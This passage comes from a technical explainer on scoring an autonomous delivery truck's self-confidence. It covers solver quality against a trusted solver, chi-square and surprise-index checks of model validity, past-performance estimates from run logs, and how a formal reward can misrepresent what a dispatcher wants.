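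The drawback is that the distance between classes depends on how many classes there are. In this example, capture counts as twice as bad as a late delivery. Suppose the dispatcher adds a class for very late deliveries, between capture and late, and no simulated run falls into it. Capture moves one place further from the acceptable classes, the denominator rises to 0.5, and the score drops to 0.38, even though the truck's results haven't changed. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore settle the classes before looking at any scores, and shouldn't compare scores from different lists of classes.

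With only two classes, success and failure, the ratio reduces to the odds of success. The score is then $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so a 95% chance scores 0.9 whatever the margin. Israelsen and colleagues consider the simple odds suitable for tasks in which a run either succeeds or fails and the margin doesn't matter.

The evaluator can also score different outcomes separately, each against its own threshold. Examples include craters hit, where fewer is better, and packages delivered, where more is better. The simulator can be a neural network or anything else that predicts how a run will unfold, so the method doesn't need an MDP. Conlon and colleagues report scores from 0 to 1, or as phrases from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". A supervisor needs to know which scale is in use, because a score of 0.3 is below the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale but above the midpoint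 of the original one.

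## How does the agent judge the quality of its own planner?

Solver quality is meant to show whether a low expected outcome comes from a hard job or a weak planner. Ideally, the agent would compare its planner's policy with the optimal one, but if it had the optimal policy, it would use it. The truck falls back on tree search when value iteration is too slow to find the optimal policy, so this comparison is unavailable in the cases where the planner's quality is in doubt.

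In their 2025 paper, Israelsen and colleagues set three requirements for a workable substitute:

- It must reflect how competent the agent is when it uses this solver on this particular task.
- It must allow comparison between different kinds of solver, such as value iteration and tree search.
- It must extend to any task of the same class, including road networks the agent has never seen.

Under the first requirement, even a crude planner should score well on an easy task. If the gang is far away and the truck nearly always goes where the software steers it, such a planner may find a nearly perfect route.

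### What to compare

Comparing the values that two solvers assign to each state works for two runs of value iteration, but tree search only estimates values for the states it reaches in its simulations. Most positions of the truck and the gang would have no tree search estimate to compare.

Another option is coverage, the share of states and actions for which a solver has an answer. Coverage is easy to measure but a poor guide to quality. For example, value iteration stopped after two sweeps has an answer for every state, but its answers are worse than those of a well-tuned tree search that covers only a small part of the problem.

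Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the spread of total rewards over many simulated runs. A policy from any algorithm can drive a simulated truck, and the agent already needs these runs for its expected outcome score. They say that the simulations usually take less time than finding the policy. This is plausible for value iteration, which computes its whole policy once, but less so for tree search, which plans again in each state. A thousand runs of ten steps could require 10,000 searches, each simulating hundreds of futures, although the agent can save time by storing its choices for states that recur.

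### A stronger planner as the reference

The group compares the agent's planner, which it calls the candidate solver, with a stronger reference planner, the trusted solver. The trusted solver can be any algorithm that uses more time, memory or processing power than the agent has on the job. It must be able to produce a policy for any task the agent might meet. It doesn't have to be optimal, although the score is more meaningful the closer the solver is to optimal.

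The truck can't run the trusted solver just before a delivery, for the same reason it can't run value iteration. The solution draws on empirical hardness models, which Kevin Leyton-Brown and other computer scientists developed to predict how long an algorithm will take on a particular instance of a hard problem. Theory usually gives a worst case for problems of a certain size, but two problems of the same size can take very different amounts of time. An empirical hardness model is trained on the measurable features and running times of problems the algorithm has already solved. Israelsen and colleagues adapted the idea in 2018 to predict rewards.

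The designer does the expensive part in advance:

1. Choose training tasks that differ in relevant features, such as the number of junctions.
2. Solve each task with the trusted solver, simulate the resulting policy many times and record the total rewards.
3. Train a model to predict the mean and spread of those rewards from the features of the task. This is the surrogate model, which stands in for the trusted solver.

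When the dispatcher assigns a new delivery, the agent does the rest:

4. Plan with the candidate solver and simulate its policy many times.
5. Use the surrogate to predict the rewards that the trusted solver would have earned on this network.
6. Compare the two reward distributions.

For the delivery problem, Israelsen and colleagues generated 500 random road networks with between 8 and 35 junctions and varied the probability that the truck goes where the software steers it. They dropped 159 networks that were too dense for people to read easily, or on which the truck started right next to its goal or the gang, and trained the surrogate on the other 341. The surrogate consisted of two small neural networks, one for the mean reward and one for the spread. Each had only two inputs, the number of junctions and the steering probability.

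### From two distributions to a score

The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. If $p_T$ and $p_C$ are the reward distributions for the trusted and candidate solvers, the distance is

$$H=\sqrt{1-\int\sqrt{p_T(r)\,p_C(r)}\,dr}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The group describes each distribution by its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and treats it as a bell curve, which gives

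$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_T\sigma_C}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_C)^2}{4(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_C^2)}\right).$$

$H$ measures distance but not direction, so it can't show whether the candidate is better or worse than the reference. The score therefore also needs the sign of the difference between the means.

It also needs a sense of scale. Suppose one planner always earns almost exactly 1 point and the other almost exactly 2. Their distributions don't overlap, so $H$ is nearly 1. But if rewards on the training tasks range from −1000 to +1000, a difference of one point is trivial. The group corrects for this with a scale factor,

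$$f=\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L},$$

where $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. With two corrections to the printed formula, which the next part explains, the score is

$$q=\operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\,\sqrt{f}\,H,\qquad I_S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-5q}}.$$

The choice of the square root is a matter of judgment. The 2018 paper justifies it only by saying that it gives results that "make sense", and suggests that user studies could find a better exponent.

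The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the candidate is as good as the trusted solver. Suppose the trusted solver averages 300 points on a network and the candidate averages 100, both with a standard deviation of 200, and that rewards in the training data span 4,000 points. Then $f=0.05$, $H=0.34$ and the score is 0.81. If the candidate averages −100 instead, its score drops to 0.54. The two planners that differ by a single point get a score within 0.06 of 1, as they should.

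Israelsen and colleagues deliberately put solver quality on a different scale from expected outcome, which runs from −1 to +1. They want people to read solver quality loosely as the competence gained or lost by using the candidate solver instead of the trusted one. It isn't literally a ratio, so a score of 0.54 doesn't mean 54% of the reward. The dispatcher has to remember that 0.5 is a fairly good expected outcome but a poor solver quality.

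### Two apparent slips in the formula

The formula in the April 2025 preprint differs from the one above in two places. It subtracts the candidate's mean from the trusted solver's mean, which reverses the order in the 2018 paper. A planner that beat the trusted solver would therefore score below 1. But the preprint takes a score near 2 to mean that the agent is much more competent, so the reversal is almost certainly a mistake.

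The other problem, which dates from 2018, is that both papers divide $q$ by 5 inside the exponential, where the formula above multiplies. Both say that this makes the score level off near $q=\pm1$, but only multiplication does that. At $q=1$, multiplication gives a score of 1.99, while division gives 1.10. As long as the gap between the means is smaller than the range of training rewards, $q$ stays between −1 and 1. Division would then keep every score between 0.90 and 1.10, so a very poor planner would score nearly as well as the reference.

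Judging by the published scores, the group seems to have calculated correctly but misprinted the formula. Both papers include a toy example in which the candidate has a lower average reward than the trusted solver. The reward axis runs only from −0.2 to 0.2, and with a global range of 5, the reported score is 0.667. The worse planner scored below 1, so the calculation must have used the 2018 sign.

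The same number, 0.667, rules out division by 5, because $q$ would then have to be about −3.5, which would require the two means to be at least 60 points apart. With multiplication, a gap of about 0.1 is enough, and this fits on the plot. An implementation of the score should therefore use the candidate's mean minus the trusted solver's, and multiply by 5.

### What search depth did to the score

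Tree search is convenient for testing the score because an experimenter can weaken the planner by changing one setting. Israelsen and colleagues varied the search depth on two road networks, one with 13 junctions and one with 45. The truck earned 2,000 points for a delivery, and lost 2,000 for a capture and 200 for each step on the road. It went where the software steered it 70% of the time. For these tests, the group ran the trusted solver instead of a surrogate.

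| Depth, 13 junctions | Score | Depth, 45 junctions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 7 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 13 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 16 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 19 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 22 | 0.91 |
| 9 (reference) | 1.00 | 25 (reference) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 28 | 1.08 |

On the small network, depths 6 to 10 match the reference, while depths 1 to 3 fall well short. On the large network, the researchers count only depths 22 and 28 as similar. They don't set a cut-off for similarity, and calling 0.91 similar seems generous when a dispatcher might have to act on it.

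A search ten steps deep scores 1.01 on the small network but only 0.43 on the large one. An operator who had only watched the truck in the small town would have had no reason to expect this drop, which is the kind of limit the score is meant to reveal.

Oddly, depth 1 scores 0.83 on the large network, higher than any depth from 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a truck with almost no foresight keeps moving, while a truck with moderate foresight sees the gang coming and hesitates. Each step loses 200 points, so a truck that the gang catches after three steps ends with a better total (−2,600) than one that dodges the gang for 25 steps and then delivers every doughnut (−3,000).

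So depth 1 scores high because its runs end with little penalty, and some may end that way because the gang catches the truck. The high score doesn't show that depth 1 is a good delivery planner. Scoring by total reward caused the same problem for expected outcome.

The rewards may distort the results for deeper searches too. With the discount factor of 0.95 used on this network, the total penalty for 14 more steps on the road is slightly larger than the penalty for immediate capture. A search that looks 14 or more steps ahead without finding the goal could therefore rate surrender above escape. Part of the improvement from depth 16 onwards might come from trucks that surrender sooner, although some of it presumably comes from searches that reach the goal. Delivery rates would distinguish these two causes better than rewards can.

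In other tests, which did use a surrogate, the group compared planners of depth 3 and depth 1 with a depth-8 reference on the small network, varying the probability that the truck went the way it was steered. The depth-3 planner scored slightly better than the reference when that probability was one quarter and slightly worse when it was three quarters. The depth-1 planner was moderately worse than the reference at the lower probability and much worse at the higher one. This makes sense because looking eight steps ahead helps little when the truck rarely goes where the software steers it.

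The group also varied the exploration constant, which controls how often tree search tries neglected branches. The surrogate predicted that the reference would do best with reliable steering and a high constant. When the steering probability was below about 0.65, adjusting the constant made little difference. A designer could learn from this that a truck with unreliable steering needs some other change to its planner, before building anything.

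All these candidates were tree searches with different settings, so the experiments didn't compare different kinds of solver. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledged this in 2018 but said it wasn't a limitation because the score depends only on reward distributions, which is true of the formula itself.

### A reference can be poor

A score of 1 means the planner is as good as the trusted solver, which is only reassuring if the trusted solver is good. According to the 2018 paper, the trusted solver could be optimal or abysmal, and will probably do very badly on some tasks in any large class.

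A score well above 1 at least gives some warning that the reference may be weak, because the candidate has beaten the planner that was supposed to be better. If the reference is optimal, no candidate should score above 1, apart from sampling error, provided that the solver and the score count rewards in the same way. Here they don't, because the solver discounts later rewards and the score doesn't. The score gives no similar warning when both planners are bad in the same way, since two searches that are too shallow to find the goal could have almost identical results.

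The group's own surrogate may have been trained against a weak reference. The main text of the 2025 preprint describes a depth-8 trusted solver for the steering tests, but according to its appendix, the training data from the 341 networks came from a depth-3 solver, chosen because it coped best with a wide variety of tasks on modest computing power. But in the depth tests on the small network, a depth-3 search scored only 0.78 against the depth-9 reference. That search had fewer simulations per decision than the solver in the appendix, so the comparison is rough, but depth 3 looks like a low standard for networks of up to 35 junctions.

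### What the surrogate leaves out

The surrogate also makes the same prediction for any two networks with the same number of junctions and the same steering probability, because its inputs don't include the distance to the goal or the gang's starting position. For example, one 20-junction network might have an open road to the goal, while another with the same steering probability has the gang parked across the only route. The trusted solver would do well on the first and badly on the second, but the surrogate predicts something in between for both. A candidate solver as good as the trusted one would then score above 1 on the first network and below 1 on the second.

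This is a serious problem because solver quality is supposed to distinguish a weak planner from a hard job. If the surrogate is crude, the score also reflects how hard the job is.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's errors were large and that the features they left out probably matter. They attribute the errors mainly to the randomness of the outcomes. They also argue that the errors matter less than one might think, because the candidate's rewards often differ greatly from the predicted ones. But a large difference is evidence of a bad planner only if the prediction is roughly right.

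One of the group's own plots suggests that the leak is real. It shows both scores and the result of a single delivery for each of the 341 networks. Successes are more common where both scores are high, which the group takes as a sign that the scores work. According to the appendix, however, the trusted solver planned these deliveries. If the solver quality scores also came from that solver's runs, the candidate and the reference were the same planner, and every network would have scored near 1 with an accurate surrogate. The scores were spread out instead, most likely because some networks were harder than the surrogate could predict from its two inputs.

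The group lists several better features that would help, including distances and how well connected the network is, but they wouldn't solve the problem of unfamiliar tasks. The training networks had at most 35 junctions, so even the 45-junction network from the depth tests is outside the surrogate's training range. An ordinary neural network will still produce a prediction for it, with no sign that the prediction may be unreliable. In 2018 the group recommended a surrogate that also estimates its own uncertainty, and the 2025 paper names two suitable types, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes. Either could warn the dispatcher when a score is mostly a guess.

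### When the averages mislead

The bell-curve summary can also mislead, because deliveries and captures often produce two separate clusters of rewards, and a single bell curve can be centred on a result that almost never happens. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation sometimes fits the truck's rewards poorly, and offer a version of the Hellinger distance that compares histograms instead.

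Histograms fix only part of this problem. If the two planners have the same average reward, the scale factor $f$ is zero and the score is exactly 1, however much their reward distributions differ. Suppose the trusted solver earns about −400 on every run, while the candidate earns +700 on half its runs and −1,500 on the other half. Both average −400, so the candidate is rated as equally good, although a dispatcher would consider the two planners very different.

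When the averages do differ, extra spread can move the score in the wrong direction. For example, if a trusted solver averages 300 and a candidate averages 350, both with a standard deviation of 100, and training rewards span 4,000 points, the candidate scores 1.05. A more erratic candidate with the same average but a standard deviation of 400 scores 1.16. Its score is higher because its distribution overlaps less with the trusted solver's, and the formula counts any difference between the two as an improvement when the candidate has the higher average.

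The range of training rewards also affects the score, and the most extreme runs set that range. In the earlier example, a candidate that averaged 100 against the reference's 300 scored 0.81. Training also deducted 200 points per step and 2,000 per capture, so a single run in which the truck dodges the gang for 65 steps before capture ends on −15,000. If that run widens the range from 4,000 points to 16,000, the same candidate scores 0.90, even though neither planner has changed. A designer could avoid this by ignoring the most extreme few per cent of training runs when setting the range.

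## What can the record of earlier runs say about the model and about past performance?

The agent scores expected outcome and solver quality from runs simulated with its own model, so an error in the model distorts both scores. A log of real deliveries gives the agent independent evidence. For model validity, the agent checks the log to see whether the truck and the gang moved as the model predicted. For past performance, it uses the log to estimate how well the model and the policy have worked together.

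The record can show that the model is accurate but past performance is poor, or the reverse. If the gang sits on the only road to the goal, the truck may fail ten times in a row, exactly as its model predicts. The model may also be badly wrong about the far side of town while every delivery succeeds, because the route never goes there.

### Testing the model against the log

Israelsen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the agent record its states, actions and rewards at every step of every run. If these mean the same thing in the log as in the model, only the transition model $T$ is left to check. Checking it is a goodness-of-fit problem, for which statisticians have had standard tests for over a century.

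Suppose the model gives the truck a 90% chance of reaching the junction that the software chose. In 100 logged attempts, the truck got there 70 times. The model predicted 90 arrivals and 10 misses, and the log has 70 and 30. The chi-square statistic squares each gap, divides it by the predicted count and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(70-90)^2}{90}+\frac{(30-10)^2}{10}\approx 44.$$

If the model were right, the statistic would exceed 3.84 by chance in only about 5% of such logs, and it would reach 44 in fewer than one in a million. The usual conclusion is to reject the model.

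The test gives the probability of a log at least this far from the predictions if the model is right. That differs from the probability that the model generated the log, which is how Israelsen and colleagues phrase the question. To calculate the second probability, the evaluator would also need some rival models and a judgment of how plausible each was before seeing the log.

Testing the whole network is harder because there is too little data. The 100-location network has 50,000 combinations of joint position and action, while a hundred ten-step runs supply only 1,000 transitions. The agent has to pool the transitions, for instance by assuming that steering works equally well at every junction, and pooling can hide errors. Suppose the truck always goes where the software steers it on wide roads, but only 80% of the time on narrow ones. A log with equal numbers of each has a pooled rate of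 exactly 90%, as the model predicts, so chi-square is zero even though the model is wrong about both kinds of road.

The test doesn't require a good policy, because it compares each result with the prediction for the action the truck took. But a policy that always avoids the bridge produces no data about it. Some agents also have no table of transition probabilities to test, only a simulator or a neural network. Israelsen and colleagues consider goodness of fit for these agents an open problem.

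### The surprise index

The surprise index is another candidate measure of model validity. It is the total probability that the model assigns to all observations no more likely than the one made. Suppose the model gives the gang at a junction a 60% chance of staying put, a 30% chance of going east and a 10% chance of going north. If the gang goes north, the index is 0.1. If it goes east, the index is $0.3+0.1=0.4$, and if it stays put, the index is 1.

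One turn north is weak evidence against the model, since under the model it should happen one time in ten, but repeated turns north are stronger evidence. If the gang goes north at five of ten such junctions, and the agent records each move only as "north" or "not north", the index for the whole sequence is about 0.0016.

Habbema proposed the index in 1976, in work on medical diagnosis. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, brought it to the AAAI symposium on machine self-confidence. They used Bayesian networks, which represent the joint probability of many variables by recording which ones depend directly on which. Calculating the index exactly requires the probability of every possible combination of observations, and 30 yes-or-no sensor readings have over a billion combinations. They avoid listing them all by assuming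 that the logarithms of the probabilities follow a bell curve. The agent draws random cases from the model, calculates the mean and spread of their log-probabilities, and finds where the real case falls on the curve. The paper doesn't report how accurate this method is.

Zagorecki and colleagues count only observations that are strictly less likely than the one made. This lowers the three values in the junction example to 0, 0.1 and 0.4, and it matters most when there are ties. Every sequence of fair coin tosses is equally likely, so the strict version gives each sequence an index of 0, the most surprising value possible, while counting ties would give each an index of 1. They also suggest choosing, among several diagnostic models, the one with the lowest index. By their definition that would be the worst match, so they presumably meant the highest.

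At Boulder, Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, applied the index to FaMSeC's model validity factor. They found an exact formula for measurements that jointly follow a bell curve. For $N$ measurements of $p$ numbers each, stacked into a list $y$ with predicted mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

$$SI=P\big(\chi^2_{Np}>(y-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)\big).$$

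For a single number, the surprise index is the probability that a measurement would land at least as far from the prediction as the real one did. This is the tail probability of a chi-square test. It is 0.32 when the real measurement is one standard deviation from the prediction and 0.05 when it is two.

Ratheesh and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated spacecraft following a reference orbit. They set the actual variance of its sensor noise to five levels, from half to twice what the model assumed, and did 100 runs at each. The index averaged 0.5 when the model was correct. It fell to 0 when the sensor was noisier than the model assumed and rose to 1 when it was less noisy.

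An index that settles at 1 is therefore also a sign of a wrong model, one that overstates the noise. A truck with such a model might take long detours around a gang whose position it knew quite well. Under a correct model, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a model validity score should reward that even spread rather than the highest index.

In another test, a policy learned by trial and error made 15 course corrections per orbit. The index averaged about 0.5 while the spacecraft kept to its expected path and dropped when the spacecraft strayed, which happened sooner when the starting positions were more scattered than in training. The index is useful as an alarm, but it does not separate two of FaMSeC's factors, because a weak policy can send a spacecraft off course even when the model is right.

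Another paper from the 2015 symposium, *Toward Estimating Task Execution Confidence for Robotic Bin-Picking Applications* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and Gupta, 2015), studied robots that pick parts out of a jumbled bin. Israelsen and colleagues describe its confidence measure as a goodness-of-fit test for visual identification, based on residuals, the gaps between predicted and observed values. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions*, by Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, describes a later system in which the robot rates how well it has recognized a part and judged its position. The robot uses that rating to decide whether to go ahead or call a remote human operator.

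### Checking a learned model while the robot works

Many newer robots learn a world model, usually a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action. The robot can't look up transition probabilities in such a network, but it can compare the predictions with what happens next.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a robot that predicts its observations and rewards 15 steps ahead, then averages the differences between the predictions and the real values. If the average error for either observations or rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the robot starts retraining its model and its policy.

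They tried this on a simulated walking figure, a simulated four-legged robot and a real model car at one-tenth scale. In one test, they put socks on the car's rear wheels to reduce grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the averaged observation error barely changed. Averaging across variables probably hid a sharp rise in the error of the car's predicted rate of turn, much as pooling wide and narrow roads would hide the truck's steering problem. The result supports their decision to track errors in predicted reward as well.

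Of the other methods, *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) is the closest to FaMSeC's setting because it works with MDPs. It records how well a model predicts the observed states and rejects a model that consistently fails. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) compares logged sequences of states with earlier ones, without estimating probabilities. It needs a fixed policy because changing the policy would also alter the sequences.

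*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the world model's own uncertainty as an alarm for two-armed robots. This method detected failures at a rate 3.8% higher than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters. The risk is that the model may be certain when it is wrong. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the predicted future with real observations to decide when a robot should replan. On six real tasks, this raised average success by about 9% over a baseline and halved completion time.

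Two recent surveys suggest that direct checks of this kind are still fairly new. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews only one monitoring study that tests a world model's prediction errors directly. The others monitor signs such as unusual inputs or stalled behaviour. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists several more studies that compare predicted and observed transitions, including one that checks the robot's planned actions against a separately trained model with fixed parameters.

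Nearly all of these methods produce an alarm or a new plan during a run. FaMSeC could also use one during a run, recalculating the expected outcome when the surprise index is low, but a dispatcher needs a score before the run to decide whether to send the truck.

### When a wrong model is good enough

Every model simplifies, so a chi-square test will reject any model if the log is large enough. Suppose the model gives the truck a 90% chance of reaching the chosen junction, but the true chance is 89%. In a log of 100 attempts with 89 arrivals, chi-square is 0.11, far below the cut-off of 3.84. In a log of 10,000 attempts with 8,900 arrivals, it is 11.1, so the test rejects the model. An agent that used the test's p-value as its model validity score would therefore rate a nearly perfect model lower as its log grew.

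With a small log, the evaluator may be unable to reject a wrong model. Seven arrivals out of ten is the same rate as 70 out of 100, but even if the model were correct, the truck would arrive seven or fewer times in ten about 7% of the time. The evaluator therefore couldn't reject the model at the usual 5% level.

Repeated checks are also a problem, because an agent that runs a 5% test after every delivery will eventually reject even a correct model by chance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) deals with this by computing ranges for the transition probabilities that remain valid as the log grows, however often the agent checks them.

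One way to tolerate small errors is to test a band instead of an exact value. An example in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) allows each transition probability to be off by up to 0.1. For the truck's steering, the band would run from 0.8 to 1. A true value of 0.89 is inside the band, so more driving would no longer build evidence against the model. The log with 70 arrivals in 100 is still evidence against it, because even a truck with a true value of 0.8 would do that badly in only about one such log in a hundred.

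How wide should the band be? Israelsen and colleagues quote the statistician George Box and two co-authors, who held that the question to ask of a model is whether it is good enough for the particular application. A simple delivery shows why one width won't suit every job. Leave out the gang and discounting, and suppose the route needs eight successful moves, with each failed attempt costing a step and leaving the truck where it was. If a move succeeds with probability $p$, the trip takes $8/p$ steps on average. With the nominal rewards, the average total is

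$$1000-\frac{800}{p}.$$

The average is 111 points at $p=0.90$ and 101 at $p=0.89$, so an error of one percentage point hardly matters. At $p=0.80$ it is exactly zero, so an error within the band would remove the whole margin on a job that has to break even. On a delivery with only three moves, the same error reduces the average from 667 points to 625, a difference few dispatchers would care about. The agent could tell these cases apart by repeating its outcome simulations with probabilities from the edges of the band.

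The model car also shows that the size of the prediction error isn't enough by itself to judge performance. When Domberg and Schildbach moved their software from simulation to the real car, retraining eventually brought the reward back to its simulated level, although some of the extra prediction error remained. With the socks, the averaged error stayed low while the driving got worse.

### Before the first run

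None of these tests work for a truck with no log of earlier runs on the network. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead check whether the model has the properties needed for safe and efficient planning. For example, formal verification could establish whether some sequence of actions would let the truck reach the goal, or escape the gang, with at least a required probability.

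If the check fails because no policy in the model can ever reach the goal, either the job is impossible or somebody left a road off the map, and a person should find out which before the truck leaves. A pass is much less informative, because the check compares the model with a requirement, not with the real roads. A model that omits potholes would pass at least as easily as one that includes them. The check also nearly repeats the expected outcome calculation, which already uses the model to estimate how often the truck will arrive.

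They also suggest measuring the gap between simulation and reality. An engineer could drive a real truck through the simulated manoeuvres on a test track and compare the results. The gap can be large. Domberg and Schildbach trained their car's software for 10 million steps in simulation, but on the real car the prediction error surged immediately, and the car drove jerkily and eventually crashed.

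A track test uses real data, but it has no gang, so it leaves the model of the gang unchecked. Logs from other towns are similarly limited because the gang's habits may differ from town to town. Steering errors probably carry over, since they depend mostly on the truck.

### What a past performance score could look like

Israelsen and colleagues want past performance to cover a lot, including knowledge that the model leaves out. In their example, high fuel prices make the gang either give up a chase after a fixed number of steps or wait in ambush where escape is hardest. The truck's designers may not know this, but another company's trucks may have recorded it. Past performance could then adjust or even override model validity and solver quality, which depend more on predictions. The paper gives no formula for any of this.

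Counting successes is a much simpler place to start. Suppose one truck has succeeded in 3 of 4 runs and another in 30 of 40. Both have a success rate of 75%, but the longer record is much better evidence. A standard way to account for this is to begin with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before the first run. After $s$ successes in $n$ runs, the estimated rate is

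$$\frac{s+1}{n+2},$$

and the distribution $\text{Beta}(s+1,\,n-s+1)$ describes the remaining uncertainty.

| Record | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No runs | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 0 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.52 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.95 |
| 20 of 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.86 |

If the dispatcher requires a success rate of at least 60%, a record of 3 successes in 4 runs gives a probability of about 66% that the truck meets the requirement, and a record of 30 in 40 gives about 97%.

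*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design for AI agents in general that includes an estimate of this kind for each family of tasks. Only verified outcomes change the estimate, and each is weighted by how similar the earlier task was and how reliable the evaluator is.

A count of successes doesn't show by how much each run succeeded or failed, and these margins were the group's main reason for looking beyond the success rate. The agent could include them by calculating the partial-moment ratio from logged rewards instead of simulated ones. With 3 successes in 4 runs, however, the average shortfall would be based on a single failed run.

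### Which earlier runs count?

The weights matter most when the truck has never driven on the network. Suppose its only record is 30 successes in 40 runs in another town. If those runs count in full, the estimated success rate is 0.74. If each counts as a tenth of a run, the record is equivalent to 3 successes in 4 runs, so the estimate drops to 0.67 and the interval becomes much wider. If they don't count at all, the estimate is 0.5. FaMSeC has no rule for choosing between these estimates.

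Similarity between tasks is hard to define, even for deliveries. A similarity measure should give no weight to a change of cargo from doughnuts to bread, but a great deal to the addition of a second gang. Two networks with the same number of junctions can differ greatly in difficulty, which was also a problem for the surrogate model for solver quality. A designer could learn the weights by finding which past results best predict later ones, but this requires records from many different tasks, which a new fleet won't have.

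The log can also mislead in other ways. If engineers improve the planner, the older runs come from what is effectively a different agent. If dispatchers cancel the jobs with poor scores, the log will consist mostly of easy jobs, and a 90% success rate on those is a poor guide to how the agent will do on a hard one.

Breaking a task into steps makes some old experience easier to reuse. In 2022, Tyler Frasca and Matthias Scheutz published a framework for robots to assess how well they expect to perform a task. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the framework assigns likelihoods to the conditions that must hold before and after the parts of a task. Before, during or after the task, the robot can then answer questions about how long the task should take and where it might fail.

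A truck with such a system might have a 98% chance of leaving the depot on time, a 90% chance of crossing the bridge and a 95% chance of completing the last stretch. If the steps are independent, the whole trip has an 84% chance of success. If the bridge figure comes from a log, it can be reused for any route that crosses the bridge. But the steps are probably not independent here, because a delay at the bridge gives the gang time to close in. Israelsen and colleagues also object that systems of this kind need a store of knowledge about each task, which doesn't scale well to problems with as much uncertainty as the truck's.

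In their work on competence-aware systems, Connor Basich and colleagues largely avoid the similarity problem by staying with one task. Israelsen and colleagues describe the method as extending the states of an MDP so that the agent can use its experience to distinguish normal from abnormal conditions. The agent then chooses how much to do on its own and when to involve a human, and it learns from the human's feedback. If a dispatcher repeatedly overruled the truck's software at one narrow bridge, the software might learn to request approval there and drive the rest of the route alone.

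This is probably a better use of the log than computing one score for the whole job, since it makes the agent more cautious where it has failed. But it is meant to improve the agent's behaviour on a single task, and doesn't show a dispatcher which other tasks the agent could handle.

### No record and a bad record

In the table of success rates, a truck with no runs and a truck with 20 successes in 40 both have an estimate of 0.5. The new truck might be excellent or useless, while the experienced one is almost certainly mediocre. Any single number for past performance is likely to make cases like these look the same.

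FaMSeC's 2025 table marks both a first attempt and a bad record as "lower". The 2018 scale gave the two different scores, although a truck with a mixed record would presumably score about zero, the same as a new one. The 2025 paper justifies the low score by saying there is no evidence either way about a new truck's ability, but that sounds more like a reason for a neutral score.

The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues seems to use past performance to mean both success at a task and familiarity with it. To study expected outcome separately, the paper sets past performance to its maximum of +1 and explains this value as "task encountered previously". Taken literally, this would give +1 to a truck that had failed on the same network ten times, but the table in the same paper would give that truck a negative score.

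The agent could avoid the confusion by reporting the estimated success rate together with the number of relevant runs, or with the interval. The dispatcher needs both because a new truck and a truck with a poor record call for different responses. For a new truck, a trial run with a cheap load would be worthwhile. After 2 successes in 40 runs, one more trial would add almost no information, and the dispatcher should have the software fixed or find another way to deliver the doughnuts.

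## How could the agent tell whether it has understood the user's command?

Interpretation is the hardest of the five factors to score because the agent has to compare its formal task with what the user intends. The agent can check its model against a log and its planner against a stronger planner, but neither check shows what the user wants. That evidence has to come from the user, who may be busy, answer inconsistently, or not know what matters until something goes wrong.

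In their 2025 paper, Israelsen and colleagues split the problem into correctness and coverage. Correctness is how well the preferences built into the formal task match the user's. Coverage is how well the task includes everything relevant to the job and leaves out everything else.

### A wrong trade-off and a missing ingredient

Suppose the truck can take either of two routes. The short one takes three steps, but in 20% of runs the gang catches the truck after two. The long one takes eight steps and is always safe. With the nominal rewards and no discounting, the short route averages

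$$0.8\times700-0.2\times1200=320$$

points and the long one earns 200, so the software picks the short route. A dispatcher who would rather wait five more steps than lose one load in five disagrees. This is an error of correctness, and the designer can fix it by changing a number. Any capture penalty above 1,600 points, instead of the nominal 1,000, makes the long route the better one.

Experts make such errors too. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes work from 2022 that found major flaws in hand-designed rewards for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for such rewards.

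Suppose the dispatcher also wants the doughnuts to arrive undamaged. The truck's state records only its own position and the gang's, so two runs can have the same positions and actions even if one crushes half the boxes and the other crushes none. Any reward function based on these states and actions gives both runs the same total reward, so none can make the agent prefer the run with intact boxes.

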